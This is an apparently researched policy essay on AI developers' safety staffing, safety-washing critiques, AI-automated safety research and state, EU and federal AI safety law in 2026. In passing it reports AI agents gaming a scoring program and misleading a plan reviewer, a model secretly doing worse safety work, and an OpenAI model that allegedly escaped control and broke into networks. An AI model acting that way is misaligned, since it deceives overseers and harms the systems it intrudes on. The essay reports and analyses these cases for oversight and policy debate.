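It advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including making models more powerful, marketing, sales and fundraising, unless they have great confidence in the leadership. It argues that such work mainly speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advises even people who take safety jobs to watch how the company spends its money instead of relying on its statements, to keep friends outside the company, and to remain financially able to quit.

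80,000 Hours now gives more urgent advice, telling employees of frontier developers that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". If AI takes over most AI research within a few years, as Christiano thinks possible, today's researchers will lose much of their influence.

How many safety staff a company should hire is a separate question from whether an applicant should take one of the jobs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that far more people want to join developers' safety teams than the companies have room for. If one applicant declines an offer, the company may hire someone nearly as good, so the applicant's decision may make little difference. But if the company creates and fills fifty new safety jobs, fifty more people work on safety.

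The main practical limit on hiring is a shortage of experienced people. There may be plenty of applicants, but 80,000 Hours notes that these roles can be very hard to fill because they require great skill, a thorough understanding of the risks, and sometimes many years of practice. A developer that doubled its safety team within a year would have to accept weaker candidates or recruit from the government institutes and nonprofits that test its models, which often can't match its salaries. Recruiting from those organizations would weaken outside oversight, offsetting part of the benefit.

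Some critics think the number of safety staff hardly matters. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no developer has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, so one more researcher won't improve the odds by much.

### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote it with 23 co-authors. The paper estimated that only 1–3% of publications on AI dealt with safety, and argued that several basic problems remained unsolved, such as how to tell whether a capable model is being honest.

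The target is a share of the research budget, and AI developers spend much of that budget on computing power. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on research, with $6 billion going to computing and $3 billion to people. If it devoted a third of that budget to safety, split in the same proportions, safety work would get $2 billion for computing and $1 billion for staff. At $1 million per employee, including pay and overheads, that would fund 1,000 people. These figures are invented. No frontier developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety.

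One advantage of a fixed share is that the safety budget grows automatically when the company spends more on making its models powerful. The budget also covers the computing power that Shlegeris's ten employees would struggle to get. A developer that adopted the target alone would have less to spend on competing, but no developer would fall behind if they all adopted it.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Training on human feedback makes a model easier to control, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably sped up the whole field. A company could meet much of the one-third target by relabelling existing work. An auditor would need a definition strict enough to prevent that, and companies would dispute the definition. The one-third figure expresses a priority, because nobody can say how much risk a billion dollars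 of safety research removes. A third might be too little, or more than researchers could use well.

### Whether AI can do the work instead

A company might reasonably ask why it should hire 1,000 people if its models could soon do their jobs. According to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), developers' main strategy for making AI safe is to use AI to speed up safety research.

The best evidence that it can work comes from Chen and colleagues in August 2026. They had teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared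 their results and kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80%, the method scored 50%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five such tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. This made it hard to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test.

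For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

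The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they needed for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

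In the experiment on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 did the research and, within about 60 hours, raised the unfinished model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72%. This work is close to what a safety team does, at least for faults that someone already knows how to measure.

Work on other faults is harder to automate. Before anyone had noticed the password fault, there would have been no test for it, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach. They add that some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each attempt take far longer than half an hour. Somebody also has to decide what is worth measuring, and frmsaul expects human researchers to keep doing so and to have more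 time for it as AI takes over the rest of the work.

Choosing research projects well takes judgement, and AI has done poorly on a direct test of it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then used the scores to create 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers considered one clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models had scores that could not be distinguished from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

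With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. The human lead is also less impressive than it looks, because researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time before the discussions, and the test keeps only cases in which they were confident and saw a large difference. The test measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little computation and no web search.

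Evidence from other fields is mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas went on to publish. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the papers on expected chance of success. *rTaste* (2026) cites work showing that models asked whether a proposal is sound have a strong tendency to approve it, which is a serious flaw in a safety reviewer. But Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, although they mostly failed to pick better questions. According to an analysis they cite, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

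If that analysis is right, people's advantage in judgement may not last long. For now, AI models still struggle with even ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A company that hands safety research to AI also needs people who can tell whether the AI did it honestly. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

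Because AI agents can do research cheaply, a developer needs fewer people to try out training methods and more to look for faults that nobody has measured, design tests for them and check the agents' work. Checking could take a lot of people. The agents produced far more methods than anyone could rerun by hand, so Chen and colleagues used another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, to review the code and look for cheating. A reviewer built on the same model may share the agents' blind spots, so a developer that wants an independent check will still have to employ people to do it.

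## The case against relying on safety staff at developers

Some of the people most worried about AI advise others never to join a developer's safety team, and a few would rather the companies didn't create the jobs. They mostly accept that safety researchers are capable and sincere, but they expect a developer racing its competitors to use good safety work to build stronger models, to point to its safety team when anyone proposes a law, and to overrule the team when it recommends stopping. If they are right, hiring a thousand more safety researchers would leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

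### Speeding up development

A fault that makes a model dangerous often makes it hard to sell as well. A bank won't let an AI agent into its systems if the agent steals passwords when it gets stuck. Once safety staff have trained the agent to ask for access instead, the bank can become a customer. The staff have done what their supporters hoped for, but the added revenue helps the developer train a more capable model with faults that nobody has seen yet.

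Critics find the same overlap in much of what safety teams study besides training on human feedback. "Scalable oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they can't check unaided, depends on building AI that can match human researchers. Engineers can try to raise a model's score on a test designed to detect a dangerous capability. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could reveal cheaper ways to train one. Developers will probably give computing power more readily to projects that improve the next release than to projects that might delay it, so the overlap is likely to grow.

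Some critics apply the argument to whole companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. The critics argue that the founders gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and that the competition sped up AI development and did more damage than Anthropic's safety research could repair.

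Some safety jobs overlap much less than others with the work of making models more capable. Protecting a model's weights from thieves doesn't make the model more capable, and neither does checking whether it would help someone design a pathogen. A company could hire for those jobs first.

Supporters can also point out that if a developer who wanted the bank's business had no safety team, its product engineers would have to fix the password fault. Safety staff who fix such a fault therefore do little to speed up development. However, they also add little safety, since somebody else would have done the work. This reply only helps defend safety work that customers wouldn't pay for.

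Another reply is that alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, may resemble ordinary model training. If so, the people who train the newest models would have to do it. Its defenders add that today's models understand and follow instructions better than most people expected ten years ago. Critics answer that the good behaviour of current models is poor evidence about how AI far more capable than people would behave, and that users still get past current models' safeguards by prompting them.

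### Safety-washing

Critics use the term "safety-washing" for safety work that reassures people without changing what a company does. A legislator who hears that a developer employs 500 safety researchers may decide that a law can wait, and a graduate worried about AI may decide to work there. Neither can see whether those researchers have ever stopped the company from doing anything.

After Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Unlike most of the critics here, she thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from the chatbots people use now. Criminals have already misused Claude in fraud schemes. If Khlaaf is right, even a large and sincere safety team could neglect the harms people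 already suffer.

Anthropic's defenders can point to decisions that cost the company money. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons and had turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months is a long delay in this industry. But Amodei was describing his own decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety staff caused the delay or the company had other reasons to wait.

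Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company that cared about safety only for the publicity would probably have chosen a less risky subject. This is weak evidence, though, because lawyers try to list every possible risk in IPO filings.

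Even safety staff with no influence over launches may be worth having. They can keep a record of what the company knew, and researchers who spend time with worried colleagues may take the danger more seriously. If the leadership later changes its mind, the company will already employ people who know what to do.

Some critics would prefer companies to drop ceremonial safety jobs and be openly reckless, in the hope that the public would then demand rules. This would work only if public alarm produced a law before a serious accident, and in the meantime the company would have fewer people who might find the password fault. Safety-washing is a good reason for legislators to ignore the size of a safety team and ask which decisions it changed, but a much weaker reason to want a smaller team.

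### Pay, shares and loyalty

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety researcher there owns $4 million in shares and finds evidence that would cut the share price by a quarter if it became public. The researcher would lose $1 million, and probably the job, by speaking out. Even an honest researcher might keep asking for more tests before raising the alarm.

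Contracts can silence people more directly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports, citing former employees, that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses barring departing staff from criticising the company. According to the post, Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice.

Departures also distort what a safety team appears to believe. If 30 people on a team of 100 think the company is reckless and 15 of them resign, the share who think so falls from 30% to about 18%. An outsider who asked the remaining staff would get a more comforting answer, although nobody has changed their mind and the company is no safer.

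Critics doubt that new safety staff would be able to sound the alarm, which supporters often give as a reason to have them there. Companies worried about leaks are likely to keep their most sensitive information among senior people. A known whistleblower may lose access to secret work even where the law forbids dismissal, so most employees get only one chance. The danger may also grow gradually, with no single document that would convince a legislator, and an employee who waits for conclusive proof may speak up too late.

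Money and loyalty don't keep every employee quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. But Coxon spoke as he was leaving, and nobody knows how many colleagues agreed with him and kept quiet.

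People outside the companies also have interests that could bias them. A researcher at a nonprofit may depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and may find the job more pleasant than competing to train models. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss only the developers' staff for believing what suits them. Still, the staff are in a worse position in one respect, because a developer controls both their pay and much of the evidence about its own models. Developers could reduce the problem by paying safety staff in cash instead of shares and by letting former staff criticise them.

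### Drawing experts away from outside oversight

Suppose that 40 people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model for dangerous hacking skills, and that one developer already has 400 safety staff. If the developer hires 20 of the 40, its safety team grows by 5%, the outside group shrinks by half, and the people who move lose their independence. A similar imbalance would arise wherever a large company recruits from small organisations.

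Critics add that anyone who can get one of these competitive jobs could probably already do valuable research elsewhere. They would prefer that person to join an independent evaluator, or a government institute that lacks the technical staff to write sensible rules. Their findings there are also more likely to reach the public, since a developer may forbid its researchers to take important findings with them when they leave.

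The supply of experts can grow, however. Well-paid safety jobs encourage students to enter the field, and some safety staff later leave and use what they learned elsewhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. But new experts take years to train, so if the most dangerous period comes within three years, developers that hire evaluators today will mostly be taking them from other organizations.

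A common defence of taking a safety job is that it would otherwise go to someone who cares less. If every worried researcher refused to apply, the company could staff its safety team with people who approved launches more readily. This is a reasonable argument for keeping careful people in existing jobs, but it gives much less support for creating new ones, because without the new job there would be no position for a careless person to fill. It also assumes that the job reduces risk and that the applicant could do nothing better elsewhere, both of which are in dispute. The argument fails for work that makes models more powerful, because anyone who thinks that work is harmful should prefer that the company hire a less capable engineer.

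Defenders also argue that developers need alignment staff to align their models and to apply methods developed by outsiders. Critics reply that ordinary engineers could follow a good published method. That may be true if the method is complete, but much safety research is less developed, and somebody has to adapt it to a new model in the weeks before a launch.

### Anthropic's split with the safety movement

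Anthropic is an important test for both sides because it began with the kind of staff that supporters want. Nolan writes that the company had a safety team before a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

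On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with what it calls a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

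The Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February 2026 dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The lobbying charge is the most open to interpretation. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).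 A company might reasonably offer Congress a compromise, but Anthropic also stood to gain from having one federal law to follow instead of many state laws.

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Safety researchers also signed, including Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study of how regulation treats companies' internal use of their models.

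A list this varied is striking but hard to interpret. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, so the two would give Anthropic opposite advice. Some signers also have commercial interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes freely available models that compete with Claude.

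The signers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, and they write that its rivals are racing too. They don't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than those rivals, so someone could agree with the whole statement and still prefer Anthropic to win the race.

Adler goes further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even of the most careful developer if it were also the furthest ahead. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own.

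Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed and so pushes others to compete on safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to this vision. Rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for the idea. But rivals may also find it easier to weaken their promises after Anthropic has weakened its own. The spokesperson's answer also doesn't explain why a company that fears self-improving AI should hurry to build it.

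Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and wrote more about this problem in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether expecting to be safer than a competitor can morally justify building something that threatens everyone's life. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, the quality of Anthropic's safety research matters less than how hard its leaders push for an agreement that would let every company slow down.

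Anthropic's history supports the critics' claim that a company can employ many sincere safety researchers and still take part in the AI race. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without those researchers, so its history can't show whether they made the race less dangerous.

### Facts and forecasts

Several of the critics' premises are factual, and the right records could test them.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
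|---|---|
| Safety work mainly speeds up development | Comparisons of models trained with and without each safety method, on the tasks customers pay for |
| Safety teams don't change decisions | Every recommendation to delay or restrict a model, and what executives did next |
| Shares and loyalty soften warnings | Anonymous risk estimates from staff with large and small shareholdings, repeated after they leave |
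| Hiring drains outside organisations | Where new safety staff worked before, and how long their old posts stayed empty |

Researchers could collect much of the evidence on hiring from public career histories. The developers hold most of the rest, and unless they share it, critics can't prove their case and supporters can't easily refute it.

Complete records still wouldn't end the disagreement, because it also depends on forecasts. Suppose that developers have a 20% chance of learning to control AI far more capable than people before anyone builds it, that outside researchers have an independent 80% chance, and that either group's success would be enough. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Suppose that hiring many more safety staff would raise the developers' chance to 21% but also speed up AI, leaving the outsiders less time. The hiring would do more harm than good if the outsiders'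 chance fell by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If the outsiders had started with only a 20% chance, it would have to fall by more than about one point.

These figures are invented, and the calculation favors the outsiders by assuming that developers would adopt their solution. But it shows how two people could agree on every fact about a safety team and still disagree about whether to enlarge it. Someone who trusts outside research and wants more time for it will see even a slight acceleration as harmful, while someone who expects developers to build such AI soon, regardless of what others do, will want them to have as many safety staff as possible.

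The difficulty of the problem also matters. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the problem if the company is careful and competent enough. People who think the problem is much harder see grim prospects at every developer. They want companies to stop building more powerful models until researchers understand them better, which safety staff can recommend but usually can't order.

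## The case for binding law

Legislators can require safety measures that safety staff can only recommend. Supporters of compulsory oversight argue that sincere executives and a large safety team won't be enough as long as careful developers lose business to careless ones.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described how strong this pressure had become by September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep producing better models to justify the valuations they were seeking from investors. Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over the next five years, which the leading developers can recoup only by outpacing their competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the companies keep debating whether they should stop. Such doubts won't slow a company whose executives expect a rival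 to take its place.

### Two companies and a costly check

Suppose that two developers are each about to release a model and must decide whether to check it thoroughly for faults such as a tendency to steal passwords. The figures here are invented. A launch is worth $1,000 million to each company, and the check costs $100 million. If only one company checks, it also launches later and loses $300 million of business to its rival. Skipping the check makes a scandal more likely, and a scandal would hurt the whole industry, so every skipped check costs each company $150 million on average.

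The table shows the two companies' profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first.

| | Second company checks | Second company skips |
|---|---|---|
| **First company checks** | 900 and 900 | 450 and 1,150 |
| **First company skips** | 1,150 and 450 | 700 and 700 |

If the second company checks, the first earns $1,150 million by skipping and $900 million by checking. If the second company skips, the first earns $700 million by skipping and $450 million by checking. Either way, the first earns $250 million more by skipping. The second company faces the same choice, so both skip and earn $700 million each, although each would have earned $900 million if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

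A promise to check doesn't solve the problem, since each company still gains $250 million by breaking it. Companies that compete over many launches might keep the promise, because each could agree to keep checking only as long as the other did. But each would need to know whether the other had checked, and developers do much of their testing in private.

Now suppose a regulator detects every skipped check and fines the company $300 million. If its rival checks, a company earns $850 million by skipping and $900 million by checking. If its rival skips, it earns $400 million by skipping and $450 million by checking. Both companies therefore check, neither pays a fine, and each earns $200 million more than it would have without the law.

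A fine of $200 million would not change the developer's decision, because it would still make $50 million more by skipping the check. If the regulator caught only one skipped check in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

The case for binding law assumes that a careless developer gains more by being careless than it loses through damage to its reputation. Supporters of self-regulation dispute this. In the example, if skipping the check cost a company more than $400 million in lost trust, both companies would do the check without any law.

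### What the law required in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI. The main binding rules came from American states and the European Union, and one of the best known had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Companies covered | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
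| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

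SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. The company may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

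The law also requires the company to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run an intrusion test before every launch, then skips one. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But skipping the test would not violate this requirement if the framework never mentioned intrusion tests. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

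The fine is too small to solve the problem in the two-company example. Even if the state caught every skipped check, skipping would still pay $249 million more. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even $10 million would have been too little. A company could be fined more if one decision broke several duties, but it would take 250 violations to cancel the gain.

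Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing violations. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state must rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

An incident in July 2026 exposed another gap. An experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks and spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.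 It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. According to the Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that escapes but hurts nobody, even though the escape is an early warning.

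Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but gives government bodies some power to check their claims. The report still recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and get more information about serious incidents. The public will learn a little more in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

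New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Companies' duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the state can't have enforced them yet.

Illinois went further in mid-2026. Its law shares most of its definitions and enforcement methods with the other two but also requires large developers to have an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The audit requirement would make something close to the Accord's third layer compulsory. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so three states could in effect set the rules for the whole country.

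The EU AI Act has a wider reach and much larger fines. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

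In 2025, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice for the European Commission that details how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way. The code also fills the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed in California, since it calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

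The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. In the two-company example, a fine of that size would make checking worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above about 21%. But the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, and its cases against large technology companies under other laws have often taken more than a year. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is too early to know whether the threat of a fine will change how companies behave.

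### Whether federal law has displaced the states

No federal law had overridden the three states' rules by early December 2026, though Congress could pass one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). As of mid-November, a comprehensive bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

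KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) warns that state laws may also face challenges from the Trump administration under Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

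### Using older powers

Some opponents of new AI laws, including President Trump, point out that companies can already face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. Authorities have begun to test how far existing law applies.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. According to Barmann, the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state is seeking damages and a court order to stop the risky testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The reply is self-interested, but lawsuits do have a weakness here. A developer that discloses a failure gives the state evidence against itself, so it may escape a suit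 by staying silent. A law requiring every developer to report such failures would reduce the advantage of silence.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users under product liability, negligence and deceptive-practices law, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. On 12 November, online safety and consumer organisations sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These cases could take years, and judges will have to apply doctrines that were not designed for AI agents.

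The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also used its existing powers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the commission was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI and had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

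The commission can subpoena documents a company would rather keep private, a legal power that no outside auditor under the Accord has. However, the commission polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it can more easily act against a company that lied about a safety test than against one that openly ran no test. It also generally can't fine a company for a first deception, only for later breaking an order the commission has obtained against it.

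### The June 2026 export controls

The federal government acted much faster against two of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the events. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. In early June, Trump's executive order on voluntary review stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable.

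OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration approved a wider release in early July. No law required OpenAI to ask for permission, but the company had just seen what could happen to a competitor's models.

Supporters of binding law can draw two lessons from this. The first is that the government can stop the release of a model quickly, so a legal power to do so could work in practice. The second is that companies need protection from arbitrary use of that power. Because the White House has kept its review framework private, developers can't know in advance what will satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

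The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries that a president could use the same power to reward friends and punish critics, and notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its concern would apply to any president. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

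### Companies that ask for law

The two-company example suggests why a developer might skip a check and still lobby for a law against skipping it. If the fine is large enough, both companies earn more than they would without one. A chief executive can therefore think the race is too fast and still be unwilling to slow down alone.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for frontier development to slow down, and described the Accord as only "a start". In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft. Under this system, the government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse its release. In the two-company example, this power would work better than a fine, because neither company could reach the market first by skipping the check.

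OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, proposes a weaker version. Congress would adopt the main requirements of the state laws and add annual independent audits. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. The center could recommend changes but not stop a release. After deciding what to do, the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

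In return, Congress would override state laws that deal with the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could override the states immediately, while the federal tests, definitions and qualified auditors might take years to develop. In the meantime, companies would have fewer binding duties than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system works.

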